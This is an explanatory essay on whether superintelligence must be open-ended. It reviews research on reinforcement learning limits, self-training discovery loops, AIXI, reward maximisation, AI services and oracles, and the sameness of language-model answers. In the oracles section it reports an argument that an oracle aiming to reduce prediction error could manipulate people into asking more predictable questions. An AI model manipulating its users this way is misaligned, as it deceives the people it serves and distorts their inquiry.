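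Several experiments suggest that the answer depends on how often the model already succeeds. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) trained very small language models on 9 million simple puzzle games. In these games, a key usually opens a chest, but if it fails twice, the better choice is to try another tool, such as a hammer. When this switch appeared in at most 1 of 232 such decisions in the games, none of 90 reinforcement learning runs learned it. Training even made the switch rarer, because the key usually worked and kept earning rewards. But with four to eight times as much training at the 1-in-232 level, 15 of 20 runs learned it.

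The number of groups in which at least one attempt switched and won predicted success. A run with about 35 such groups had even odds of learning the switch. So an ability that seemed out of reach was just rare, and the researchers estimate that an ability ten times rarer would need about 40 times their original budget. A more informative reward may also help. According to *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), a reward that is correct and gives frequent enough feedback can teach a model behavior it had almost no chance of producing before.

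Combining skills can fail for the same reason. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, found that models could perform every step of a task reliably and still fail to learn the whole task by reinforcement learning, because no attempt during training put the steps together correctly. Training on a modest number of worked examples of the whole task fixed this. *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (2026) reports a similar result with programs. Models that had seen only the simplest tasks solved at most 1% of tasks one level deeper, even after reinforcement learning and with 64 attempts. When a model had already seen some of the deeper tasks, reinforcement learning raised the share it solved with 64 attempts by 2.1 percentage points, but this advantage disappeared by 512 attempts.

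Worked examples also explain the largest gain among these studies. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) looked for problems their models very rarely or never solved, and had a teacher model write solutions to 20 of them before each of three rounds of reinforcement learning. This raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 percentage points, whereas ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. That is an impressive effect for so few examples, but the models didn't find those solutions themselves. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) concludes more generally that when reinforcement learning does create an ability, the ability comes from the search, interaction or new information that accompanied the training.

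My own reading would be too generous to either side if it treated the base model's limits as the limits of human knowledge.

 

Yue and colleagues compare a trained model with its base model, not with what people know. If a base model solves an open problem once in a thousand attempts and a verifier picks out the correct solution, that is a discovery, even though training added nothing. The theorems that AI systems have proved don't settle the dispute either, because the base model might have found the same proofs with enough attempts. The finding that the range of solvable problems sometimes shrank during training is more worrying for endless discovery. A system that kept training on its own successes might become very reliable at a shrinking set of problems.

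### A loop that trains on its own discoveries

Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026), in *NOVA*, study this possibility mathematically. They imagine a system that repeats four steps:

1. Generate: the model produces a batch of candidates, such as proofs or molecules.
2. Verify: a verifier accepts or rejects each one, and may make mistakes.
3. Accumulate: the system adds the accepted candidates to its store.
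4. Retrain: the store changes how likely the model is to produce each candidate next time.

They prove that the loop will eventually find everything in a finite domain if it meets four conditions. It must never lose a valid discovery or accept an invalid candidate. The verifier must have some minimum chance of accepting each valid candidate. And while anything remains undiscovered, the model must keep producing undiscovered items often enough that the chance of finding one doesn't fade away. Even then, finding everything may take an extremely long time. A finite domain also runs out of things to discover, so the theorem doesn't show that discovery can continue forever.

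Retraining can easily break the condition about fading chances. Suppose a theorem has an algebraic proof and a geometric one, and the model produces one proof per round, with both equally likely at the start. It finds the algebraic proof first, and each retraining then doubles the odds in favor of that proof. The chance of seeing the geometric proof is 1 in 3 in the next round, then 1 in 5, 1 in 9, 1 in 17 and so on. These chances shrink so fast that the model has a 42% chance of never finding the geometric proof, even if the loop runs forever. Avestimehr and colleagues call this lock-in.

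Their remedy is to anchor the model to a base distribution, which is a fixed set of probabilities that retraining doesn't change. It might come from the original model or from continued training on the original data. The rule for the new probability of a candidate x is:

new Q(x) ∝ Q(x)^ρ × B(x)^(1−ρ) × e^(γs(x))

Q(x) is the model's current probability of producing x, B(x) is the probability of x under the base distribution, and s(x) is a score that is higher for candidates the system is meant to reinforce. The number γ sets the strength of that reinforcement. Without anchoring, ρ is 1, so B drops out and every advantage carries over in full to the next round. Anchoring makes ρ less than 1, which causes old advantages to fade.

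In the example of the two proofs, suppose ρ is one half, which also halves the strength of each new reinforcement in their model. The odds in favor of the algebraic proof then approach 2 to 1 but never exceed it. The geometric proof has at least a 1 in 3 chance of appearing in each round, so it is practically certain to appear eventually. If the anchoring is a tenth as strong, the odds approach 1,024 to 1. The geometric proof will still appear eventually, but it could take about a thousand rounds.

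One experiment seems to conflict with this result. Yue and colleagues anchored a model by adding a penalty for moving far from where it started. Accuracy on a single attempt was similar with and without the penalty, but pass@128 was much lower with it. They tested only one penalty strength, and Avestimehr and colleagues say their rule isn't meant to describe how neural networks learn. Still, developers can't assume that anchoring will preserve variety in practice.

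Anchoring also limits how much the loop can improve. Avestimehr and colleagues prove that anchoring keeps every candidate's probability within a constant factor of its base probability, whether it rises or falls. A candidate with a base probability of zero stays at zero. In science, one discovery can make another vastly easier, as calculus did for much of physics. An anchored loop can make candidates that resemble past successes somewhat more likely, but only up to the fixed limit, so discoveries have little effect as stepping stones to others. Avestimehr and colleagues suggest that human experts could help by pointing the model toward candidates it would otherwise hardly ever produce.

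### False discoveries and rising costs

Mistakes by the verifier become more harmful as discoveries get rarer. Suppose the model produces 10,000 candidates, of which 1% are new and valid, 49% are valid but already in the store, and 50% are invalid. If the verifier accepts 90% of the new, valid candidates and 2% of the invalid ones, it adds 90 true discoveries and 100 false ones. More than half of the additions are therefore wrong, even though the verifier looks quite accurate.

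If the easy discoveries run out and only 0.1% of candidates are new and valid, the same verifier accepts 100 false discoveries for every 9 true ones. To keep false discoveries below a tenth of the additions, it could accept at most 0.2% of invalid candidates in the first case and 0.02% in this one. Retraining can add to the problem, because the model learns to produce more candidates like the false ones it has stored. Anchoring limits this but doesn't remove the errors.

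Formal mathematics largely avoids the problem, since a proof checker such as Lean automatically rejects invalid proofs. Laboratory tests of molecules sometimes give wrong results, and some scientific hypotheses take years to test. The loop should therefore work best where verification is quick and exact, and success there would be little evidence of how well it would work in the rest of science.

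Avestimehr and colleagues also estimate how the number of attempts a model needs grows with the number of discoveries. They assume that some valid candidates turn up much more often than others, with the jth most common having a probability proportional to 1/j^α, where α is greater than 1. The total number of attempts needed for D discoveries then grows in proportion to D^α. If α is 2, for example, the hundredth most common candidate has a probability of roughly 1 in 10,000, so the model needs on the order of 10,000 attempts to find it. Making ten times as many discoveries then takes a hundred times as many attempts, compared with about 32 times as many if α is 1.5.

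Discovery can continue even if each new discovery takes more computing power than the last. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power, which combines better hardware, more spending and more efficient algorithms, has been growing about tenfold a year. If all of that growth went into a loop with α at 2, the total number of discoveries would still roughly triple each year. That rate would fall only if computing power grew more slowly.

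These results all concern a simplified model of the loop. The cost law depends on the assumed pattern of probabilities, and real research might not follow it. The model also counts every discovery equally and treats discoveries as separate items drawn from a fixed collection. Avestimehr and colleagues acknowledge that the model leaves out new measurements, causal experiments and changes in the concepts that scientists use.

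### Inventing concepts and judging their value

A new concept can change what a search can reach. If a solution takes 20 steps and a model picks the right step half the time, the model will succeed about once in a million attempts. If a new concept shortens the solution to five steps, it will succeed once in 32. Cao and Yang use the term "vocabulary gap" for the difficulty of inventing such concepts and keeping them for later use.

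Their two conditions for a useful concept, a net saving in description length and newly solvable problems, must hold across a whole family of problems, because almost any label can shorten the description of a single case. "Number" is useful because it applies to collections nobody has counted yet. A new concept doesn't need a new word, since people can give an old word a new, stable meaning.

Cao and Yang accept that language models form concepts, but think the models inherit them from their training data. Training to predict the next token rewards a concept only if it improves those predictions. It doesn't directly reward a model for noticing that its concepts are inadequate and inventing a better one. This is a plausible explanation for the gap, but it doesn't show that more training of the same kind couldn't close it. Predicting text about unfamiliar subjects might sometimes require a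 concept that the text never names.

Cao and Yang distinguish the verifier gap, the difficulty of knowing which new concepts to keep, from slow feedback. A drug trial may take years, but researchers know in advance what success would look like. A new concept may help with problems that nobody can state yet, and a fixed test can't measure that.

One partial answer is to reward curiosity, in the technical sense of seeking experiences that improve the system's ability to compress what it has seen. Cao and Yang think this comes closest among existing methods, because it rewards improvement in how the system represents the world. But it still measures improvement against the system's present experience. They suggest that a large group of exploring agents might keep seemingly useless concepts until one of them finds a use for them. Keeping every concept would make the search harder, however, because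 each one adds options to consider at every step.

Cao and Yang rank AI systems by how much of this work the systems do themselves. Ordinary chatbots answer within a framework that people supply. AlphaEvolve repeatedly improves its candidate solutions, but a fixed verifier scores them. DreamCoder can add reusable concepts to its library, and automated research systems can explore different hypotheses and experiments, though people still provide the subject and the standard of success. At the highest level, a system would invent concepts across many subjects and revise its own standards. Cao and Yang wrote in July 2026 that no current system clearly did this.

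The verifier gap may be less of an obstacle than it sounds, because a concept can prove useful on current problems long before anyone sees its full value. Rudolf Clausius introduced entropy in 1865 while working on the theory of heat, and physicists kept using it because it helped with problems they already had. In 1948, Claude Shannon used a version of it to found the mathematical theory of communication, which Clausius could not have foreseen.

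## What are the strongest reasons to doubt the claim?

Even if fixed goals and fixed data make discovery harder, a superintelligence might not need to set its own goals. The best-developed mathematical theory of machine intelligence describes an agent that never sets its own goals. Some researchers think that an ordinary reward, a large collection of limited AI tools, or a machine that only answers questions could be enough for superintelligence. The claim could also be true but mean very little under Hughes and colleagues' definition of open-endedness.

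### An ideal agent with a given goal

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who also co-wrote *From AGI to ASI*, wanted a definition of intelligence that would apply to any machine. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they compared many psychologists' definitions and concluded that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

To turn this into a number, they represent the goal as a reward that the environment sends the agent at every step. The agent isn't told the goal, so it has to learn what earns reward. They compare this to training an animal, whose goal is fixed in the narrow sense that it only wants treats, but flexible in the broader sense that the trainer can give treats for any trick.

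The score of an agent π is:

Υ(π) = the sum, over every computable environment μ, of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ, where total reward never exceeds 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so an environment with a 20-bit description has 1,024 times the weight of one with a 30-bit description.

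These weights favor agents that apply Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 next, although a more complicated formula produces the same four numbers followed by 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring intelligence by the quality of decisions but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the weights.

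AIXI, which Hutter introduced in 2000, is the agent with the highest possible score. It treats every computable environment as a hypothesis about its world, and initially gives simpler ones higher probability. After each observation it updates these probabilities, then takes the action with the highest expected long-run reward. AIXI would need unlimited computing power, so nobody can build it, but programs can approximate it.

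If this measure is right, the most intelligent possible agent gets its goal from outside, and choosing goals is not part of intelligence. Legg and Hutter considered agents with no objective and remarked that the intelligence of such an agent would be unobservable and of no practical consequence.

Genewein and colleagues think that more computing power alone could in theory take an AGI to ASI, partly because approximations of AIXI improve with more of it. They doubt that this would work in practice, partly because any feasible search needs shortcuts. Even strong chess engines search only a small part of the possible games. If an assumption that narrows the search excludes the best answers, more computing power won't find them. Large groups of agents might still make progress, and they cite an estimate that the number of AI copies developers can run might grow about 25-fold a year, which would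 turn 10,000 copies into more than 150 million in three years.

Genewein and colleagues describe their search as "open-ended", so this theoretical argument isn't really an alternative to open-endedness. But it suggests that a search can go on indefinitely while somebody else supplies the standard of success.

### Would AIXI be open-ended?

Whether AIXI keeps exploring depends on the world it is in. If it faces two slot machines, one of which pays better, it tries both for a while because finding the better machine will earn more later. But it gets no bonus for novelty, and Genewein and colleagues note that it stops exploring once it is sufficiently certain. After that, it would pull the same lever forever. If it were instead rewarded for every new theorem, it would have a reason to keep finding theorems.

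A high score doesn't require endless discovery, though. In a common version of the measure, later rewards count for less, say 1% less at each step. At that rate, a lemma used in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) implies that an agent would score within 0.00005 of AIXI, on a scale from 0 to 1, if it copied AIXI for the first 1,000 steps and then repeated a single action forever. If rewards lost their value more slowly, the agent would have to copy AIXI for longer, but not forever. The Legg-Hutter score therefore supports open-endedness only up to some time horizon, as the argument from the definition of ASI did.

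The weights create another problem. A program for a world that rewards agents for proving theorems has to include a proof checker. If this makes the program 1,000 bits longer than the one for some very simple world, the theorem world gets 2^1,000 times less weight. Failing completely in it would then hardly affect an agent's score. But the length of a program depends on the programming language, and a language with a built-in proof checker would give this world far more weight.

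Leike and Hutter show how much the choice of language can matter. They construct one that makes AIXI almost certain of a "dogmatic" hypothesis, in which the world behaves normally as long as the agent follows one particular policy but gives no further reward if it deviates. Suppose AIXI is 99% sure of this. It then expects at most about 1% of the maximum reward from deviating, so it will stick to the policy if it expects even 2% from doing so. It will never discover its mistake, because worlds with and without this punishment look identical until it deviates. A suitable choice of language can make AIXI imitate any computable policy, however foolish. One can also push AIXI's Legg-Hutter score arbitrarily close to the minimum by measuring it in a different language from the one AIXI uses.

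This example depends on an adversary choosing the language, but *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) proves more generally that no choice of starting probabilities makes a pure reward maximizer explore enough to guarantee that it eventually acts optimally in every computable world. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), researchers had conjectured that AIXI would do so. Leike and Hutter mention giving AIXI an extra drive to explore as one remedy. This helps the case for open-endedness, since even an ideal agent with unlimited computing power may need to try things that it doesn't expect to increase its reward.

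The extra drive can itself be a fixed goal. A "knowledge-seeking" agent chooses whatever it expects to reduce its uncertainty the most. Genewein and colleagues expect such an agent to avoid stagnation and to lose interest in a trick after understanding it. Yet it too could run out of things to learn. The idealized predictor inside AIXI makes only a limited number of mistakes on any deterministic sequence that a program can generate, with the limit depending on the program's length, so hardly anything in a deterministic world would surprise such a good observer forever.

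Hayashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, argues that curiosity already follows from the theory. He studies Self-AIXI, a version of AIXI that predicts its own actions, and interprets part of its formula as a drive for "empowerment", or control over its own future. He argues that this drive leads universal agents to seek situations that leave them many options. But an agent can keep its options open without using them to make anything new, so this drive is weaker than open-endedness.

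### Is reward enough?

Nobody can run AIXI, but David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton made a similar argument about practical learners in *Reward is enough* (2021). They hypothesized that intelligence and its abilities "can be understood as subserving the maximization of reward" (quoted in Bowling, Martin and colleagues, *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, 2022). For example, a squirrel that only wants food has to recognize nuts, remember where it buried them and plan for winter, so it needs no separate reward for memory or planning. By this argument, a simple reward in a rich enough world could produce every ability that general intelligence needs.

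Maximizing reward can give an agent a reason to be curious, even if nobody rewards novelty. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per step with one that explores for 80 steps, earning 0.2 per step, and then finds a way to earn 1.0. After 100 steps the explorer has earned 36 and the other agent about 90, but the explorer catches up after 640 steps and leads from then on. A farsighted agent therefore has a reason to explore. A reason to explore can disappear if the agent is shortsighted. If each step's reward counts for 5% less than the one before, the first agent's expected total is about four times the explorer's.

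If Silver and colleagues are right, developers don't need novelty search or any other special method for open-endedness, because an agent would become inventive wherever invention increased its reward.

In TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), Herbert Roitblat calls the hypothesis "so vague as to be almost meaningless". He complains that Silver and colleagues offer no specific evidence and only point out that known solutions are consistent with it. A squirrel's memory is consistent with maximizing food, but it is hard to name an ability that isn't. In *Reward is not enough*, Glukhov (2022) argues that reward maximization fails to explain language, imitation and social intelligence, among other things. He compares the hypothesis to radical behaviorism and to the economists' picture of people as pure maximizers of gain.

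Part of this dispute may come from the word "understood". AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021), an interview with Sutton, introduces the hypothesis as the idea that maximizing reward may be enough to understand intelligence, which is different from being enough to build it. Someone can understand a bird's wing as something that helped its ancestors survive, and still not know how to make one.

Other critics focus on how people write rewards. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) objects to using a single number, because intelligent agents have to weigh conflicting objectives. Suppose a delivery robot can score 10 for speed and 0 for safety, 0 for speed and 10 for safety, or 4 for both. No weighted average of the two scores will favor the balanced option, since it always gets 4 and one of the extremes always gets at least 5. This is a real difficulty, but it doesn't support the claim that superintelligence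 requires open-endedness, because an agent with several rewards can still have fixed ones.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that a reward based only on the agent's current situation and action can't express some tasks. Novelty seems to be an example. A melody is new only the first time a musician plays it, but a reward based only on the melody would be the same every time. A reward based on the whole history would solve this, so the result limits only one common kind of reward. In any case, Bowling and colleagues treat whether rewards can express every goal as a separate question from Silver and colleagues' hypothesis. Even if rewards can express every goal, maximizing them might not produce intelligence.

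The best reply from defenders of open-endedness is that the agent might need only a reward, but a rich enough world would itself be an open-ended process. AdA had 25 billion tasks, and its novelty still began to level off. A world that never ran out of useful challenges would have to keep producing new ones, perhaps because it contained other agents that were also learning. Silver and colleagues could accept this and answer that the real world is already rich enough. Hughes and colleagues might not object much either, since they list reinforcement learning as one of four promising routes to open-ended foundation models.

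### Superintelligence as a set of services

If the world can supply the open-endedness, the AI may not have to be a single agent with plans of its own. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler described a future in which many AI services would each do a bounded task, such as translating a contract or designing a circuit, with limited time and resources. Some would automate AI research and help develop better services. Together the services could eventually do almost anything at a superhuman level, although none would need broad, long-term goals.

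Genewein and colleagues also think that superintelligence could emerge from a market of AI services, whether or not anyone planned it. Specialization might make such a system more capable than its parts. They point out that Einstein couldn't have worked out general relativity if he had needed to farm or hunt for food. But today's groups of AI agents often consist of copies of one general model with different instructions, and they gain more from working in parallel than from specializing. Nobody knows how much more capable a group of such similar agents can be than a single agent working alone.

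A defender of the claim can reply that the services and the people who set their tasks still form an open-ended system. This seems true, but it makes the claim too easy to satisfy. Human society was open-ended before it had computers, so it would remain open-ended if the only machines it added were pocket calculators. Developers could then learn nothing from the claim about what their machines must be like.

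If people stopped setting tasks, a group of services could set their own. One service could propose projects, another could pick the best of them, a third could carry it out, and a fourth could decide when it was finished and ask for the next. Each of these is an open-answer task, but the group as a whole would be handling an open-goal task. It is uncertain whether the loop would keep producing anything interesting. Hughes and colleagues warn that even two systems that are open-ended separately could interact in a way that stops both from being open-ended.

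Drexler's scenario therefore gives good reason to doubt that an ASI must be a single open-ended agent. It gives less reason to doubt that superintelligent capability needs an open-ended process somewhere, because either the people or the loop of services would provide one.

### Machines that only answer or explain

People could also keep all the choosing for themselves and use AI only for answers. An oracle is a system that answers questions, perhaps at a superhuman level, without pursuing goals. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and colleagues proposed a related design in 2025 called Scientist AI. It would form theories to explain what it observes and use them to answer questions, without acting to change the world. (Despite the similar name, it is very different from Sakana AI's "AI Scientist", which carries out research itself.)

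Suppose an oracle could solve any problem people gave it better than ten thousand experts could. It would be odd to deny that it was superintelligent just because people had to supply the problems. AI systems have already settled famous conjectures that people had posed, so this kind of ability isn't far-fetched.

One reply is that such systems won't stay passive. Genewein and colleagues expect economic pressure to favor autonomous agents, because human oversight is slow and expensive. They also point out that an oracle acts on the world through its answers. If it aims only to reduce its future prediction errors, it has an incentive to manipulate people into asking questions with more predictable answers. These are good reasons to expect agents and to be careful with oracles, but they don't show that a superintelligent oracle is impossible.

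Another reply is that some answers require new experiments. Which drug will cure a disease may depend on facts that nobody has measured, and thinking faster doesn't speed up a chemical reaction. An oracle without access to the world might therefore be unable to answer. It could, however, recommend the most informative experiment for people to run, and it would still be working on the question they had asked.

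A harder test is to ask the oracle for an important question that nobody has thought of yet. If it can't do this as well as the best scientists, it isn't superhuman at virtually all tasks, so it isn't an ASI by Genewein and colleagues' standard. If it can, it is able to find new problems as well as solve old ones, and people could keep asking it for the next one. So an oracle could be an ASI without ever setting itself a goal, but it would probably need to be able to suggest good ones.

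### A weak condition that an ASI could still fail

Another reason for doubt is that the definition of open-endedness includes very limited systems. Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo as open-ended, and a machine that only records coin flips also qualifies under some choices of loss. A developer therefore learns little from hearing that an ASI must meet the definition too.

Hughes and colleagues reasonably answer that generality and open-endedness are separate dimensions and that an ASI needs both. Even a weak condition is informative if the most general systems fail it. However, their argument that current foundation models fail it doesn't hold when the observer is human.

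An ASI could also fail the condition by becoming too capable. Hughes and colleagues concede that a system whose work people could no longer understand "would no longer be open-ended for human observers". This is awkward for a claim about all superintelligence, because a system would stop meeting the condition when it was furthest ahead of people.

Choosing a different loss doesn't obviously help. Suppose an ASI designs medicines, and one group of doctors predicts how each medicine works. They may reach a point where studying the earlier medicines no longer helps them, so learnability fails. If a second group predicts only whether patients recover, they may soon find that patients always do, so novelty fails. The system wouldn't be open-ended to either group, even though it might be the most productive inventor in history.

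A defender could choose a more capable observer, such as another AI or the ASI itself. The claim would then survive, but people couldn't check it.

Hughes and colleagues respond differently, writing that any open-ended system people want to build should "bring human observers along with it", for example by explaining its discoveries. A good teacher can make difficult work learnable, so this might postpone the problem for a long time. But it changes the claim into advice to build only superintelligence that people can learn from, and somebody could ignore that advice and still build an ASI.

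### Necessary but not sufficient

Even if all these objections fail and every ASI must be open-ended, an open-ended system could still be very far from superintelligent. Hughes and colleagues say this is true of AlphaGo, AdA and POET. They also mention the risk that a system working in a broad field might go on producing obscure theorems or useless proteins.

The definition also sets no minimum speed. Biological evolution is probably the most impressive open-ended process we know of, and it took billions of years to produce humans. A program that made one small, surprising and learnable discovery every century could be open-ended, but it would be far too slow to outdo a large group of experts.

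Zeng (2026), in *Under What Conditions Can a Machine Be Called Genuinely Creative?*, goes further and argues that open-ended systems have powerful ways of generating things, but that this alone doesn't show they are creative. Zeng lists ten requirements. For example, a creative machine has to notice what is wrong with a situation, intervene, observe the consequences, and then reconsider which part of the situation matters. Existing systems do lack some of these abilities. POET changes its obstacle courses and learns from the results, but it can't decide that obstacle courses are the wrong thing to work on.

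Other items on the list, such as responsible coexistence with people, describe creativity we would welcome, but a machine could presumably found a new science without meeting them. The more practical requirements are hard to dismiss, and they do not follow from novelty and learnability. A developer who had built an open-ended system would still have to make it general, fast and able to tell which of its discoveries were worth pursuing.

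## How varied and new are language models' answers to open prompts?

An open-ended system has to keep producing new things, and one simple check on a language model is to ask it the same question many times. Researchers usually choose tasks with many possible answers, such as naming a tree or writing a metaphor. Most of the results show models repeating themselves. These tests are easy to run and now cover more than a hundred models, so there is far more evidence about variety than about continued discovery.

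### Three kinds of measure

The simplest measure counts distinct answers. Suppose a model answers a question ten times. Six answers share one idea, three share another, and one is unlike the rest. That makes three distinct answers, but the count hides how lopsided they are. The effective number of answers takes this into account:

effective number = exp(−the sum of p × ln p over all the ideas)

p is the share of answers that express an idea, and the expression in brackets is the entropy. With shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the entropy is about 0.90 and the effective number is about 2.5. With shares of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, there are still three distinct ideas, but the effective number falls to 1.9. If the three ideas were equally common, it would be exactly 3.

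Many researchers use embeddings so that no one has to decide which answers share an idea. An embedding is a list of numbers that a program assigns to a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 if they point in the same direction and close to 0 if the texts are unrelated.

To find out whether a model's answers are new, researchers have to compare them with its training data. Comparing the answers only with each other measures variety, and a model could give varied answers by reciting different passages from its training data. It could also give the same original answer every time, which would be new but not varied.

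### Repetition within and between models

For *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) asked 20 models each of 1,100 questions ten times. They wrote 100 of the questions and took the rest from real conversations with ChatGPT. They counted two answers as different if someone who had seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other, so changing only the names in a story was not enough. The researchers labeled 1,000 pairs of answers this way to train a classifier, which judged the rest.

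OpenAI's GPT-4o gave an average of 2.9 distinct answers out of ten, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave 1.8. In one example, GPT-4o named the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid as the best car to get in 2023 all five times it was asked, while eight people at the researchers' institution named eight different cars.

Smaller models tended to be more varied than larger ones from the same family:

| Model | Parameters | Distinct answers out of 10 | Usefulness score out of 10 |
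|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 2 billion | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Gemma 2 | 27 billion | 3.03 | 3.77 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | 6.74 | 2.81 |
| Llama 3.1 | 405 billion | 3.20 | 3.39 |

The usefulness score counts only answers that differ from earlier ones and weights each by another model's rating of its quality. The smallest Llama model gave the largest number of distinct answers of all 20 models but had one of the lower usefulness scores, presumably because many of its answers were poor.

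Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, also asked whether different models give the same answers. They collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 questions based on real users' requests. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to a question was above 0.8. The average similarity between two different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the Qwen family wrote the same self-help motto, word for word. If different models tend to have the same ideas, consulting several of them adds less variety than one might expect.

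A score of 0.8 is hard to interpret without a good comparison. Answers to unrelated questions score between 0.1 and 0.2, but any two sensible answers to the same question will be more alike than that. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) therefore compared answers to the same question that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of about 0.7, and 20% to 32% scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often. So the models do repeat ideas, but much of the measured similarity comes from answering the same question.

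The time metaphors were the original study's best-known example. Jiang and colleagues saw two main groups in a plot of the answers, one about rivers and a smaller one about weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label 2,150 answers from the original project, and found rivers in 90% of them and weaving in about 3%. This suggests the answers were even more repetitive than the original description implied. However, time was among the least varied of the twelve subjects Schaeffer and colleagues tested.

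### Does the sameness persist in current models?

Schaeffer and colleagues also collected new answers from 15 more recent models. The average similarity within a model was 0.805, about the same as in the original study, and 80.5% of the new metaphors for time involved a river. The effective number of metaphors was 6.2 across all answers, but only 1.9 among answers that gave a single metaphor. Much of the apparent variety came from a few models that replied with a list.

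In a wider and more recent study, *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models for one-word answers in 96 categories, eight times each. The models included GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. A program can match one-word answers exactly, so comparing them requires no embeddings or judges. "Oak" made up 95% of the answers to "Name a tree". When the models could pick any word, 46% of the answers were "serendipity".

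People's answers vary much more. Parikh had comparable data from American students for 20 categories. On average, the most common answer made up 36% of the students' first responses, compared with 69% of the models' answers. For trees, 31% of the students said "oak". In the 14 categories with full data on people, the effective number of answers was 8.9 for people and 2.2 for models, with one vote per model. When models don't give the most common answer, they mostly give the second most common one. For example, mustard made up 91% of their condiment answers other than ketchup.

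Whether models are growing more alike depends on the measure. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, compared 15 openly available models from five families, released between 2024 and 2026, on 25 measures of meaning, wording, grammar, layout and style. Answers from the same model became more alike on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly, while answers from different models became less alike on 14 of the 21 that did.

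The average distance between models fell by 10% when measured with embeddings alone, which suggests convergence, but rose by 9.6% when Qiu and colleagues matched answers sentence by sentence. The largest differences to emerge were in how models open and close their answers, and these probably matter little to someone looking for ideas.

Parikh found no overall trend after separating small models from large ones. GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models became more conventional with successive releases, while some of the newest Claude models became less so. Repetition within a model has clearly continued into 2026, and it seems to have increased among the open models.

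### Does the range of answers fit the question?

A model should have many ideas for a poem but only one answer when asked for the fastest land animal, so more variety isn't always better. *Generation Space Size* (Yu, Jabbar and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model's answers vary more when the prompt allows more answers. It uses 9,300 pairs of prompts in which one clearly allows more answers than the other, such as "Name a land animal" and "What is the fastest land animal?".

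The best measure they tried was EigenScore, which researchers had designed to detect made-up facts. It measures how widely the embeddings of ten answers spread in different directions. With EigenScore, five models with up to 8 billion parameters put between 60% and 75% of the pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. These figures use the better of EigenScore's two best versions for each model. The smallest of three Qwen models did better on this measure than the two larger ones.

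If a pair is in the wrong order, the model's range of answers may not suit the questions, or the measure may have estimated that range wrongly. Yu and colleagues can't observe a model's true range, so to estimate one of these errors they have to assume that the other is small. They also point out that the size of the range doesn't show which answers it contains. For example, a model that always gave the same wrong answer to a trivia question would have a range of the right size.

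### How far do answers stray from the training data?

An older way to measure novelty is to look for sequences of words that never occur in the training data, but this counts a simple paraphrase as novel. *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity* (Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) compares meanings instead. It studies the SmolLM and SmolLM2 models, which have at most 1.7 billion parameters, because anyone can download their full pretraining data (the text used to train them before any fine-tuning).

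For each piece of generated text, they searched these data for the passages closest in meaning and recorded the highest similarity. They did the same for human writing that wasn't in the data, then calculated a score by dividing the model's similarity by the typical human similarity. A score of 1 means the model's text is as close to the training data as new human writing is, and higher scores mean less novelty.

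When continuing a passage written by a person, SmolLM scored about 1, and SmolLM2 was slightly less novel. Without a passage to continue, both stayed closer to their training data, especially in short stretches of text. Correct answers from models fine-tuned to follow instructions were generally further from the training data than those from the original models.

A model can give the same unusual answer every time, so the effect of fine-tuning need not conflict with the evidence of repetition. The search also covered only the pretraining data, so an answer that closely resembled a fine-tuning example could have looked new.

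Another problem is that misleading answers may score as more novel, as in one of Davydov and colleagues' own examples. Asked what happens if you swallow gum, the original model replied that it isn't harmful and scored 4.88, very close to the training data. The fine-tuned model warned of a blockage in the digestive system and scored 0.51, which is much more novel. Both answers counted as correct, although the reference answer is that the gum passes through. Blockages are very rare, so the second answer is misleading, which seems to explain some of its novelty.

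### Why do models repeat themselves?

The most commonly suspected cause of this lack of variety is training on human preferences. After a model learns to predict text, developers fine-tune it on example conversations, then often train it further to produce answers that people prefer. Suppose 55% of people prefer one joke and 45% another. Both jokes are good, but a model that maximizes approval will always tell the first.

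Developers usually limit this by penalizing the model for moving away from its earlier behavior. In a standard version, the ideal result of training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(r/β) and rescales the total to 1, where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.1 and one answer's reward is half a point higher than another's, its probability relative to the other answer is multiplied by about 148. A small difference in reward can therefore remove most of the variety, even with the penalty. Parikh cites research by GX-Chen and colleagues, which found that under common settings, a single kind of answer dominates the ideal result.

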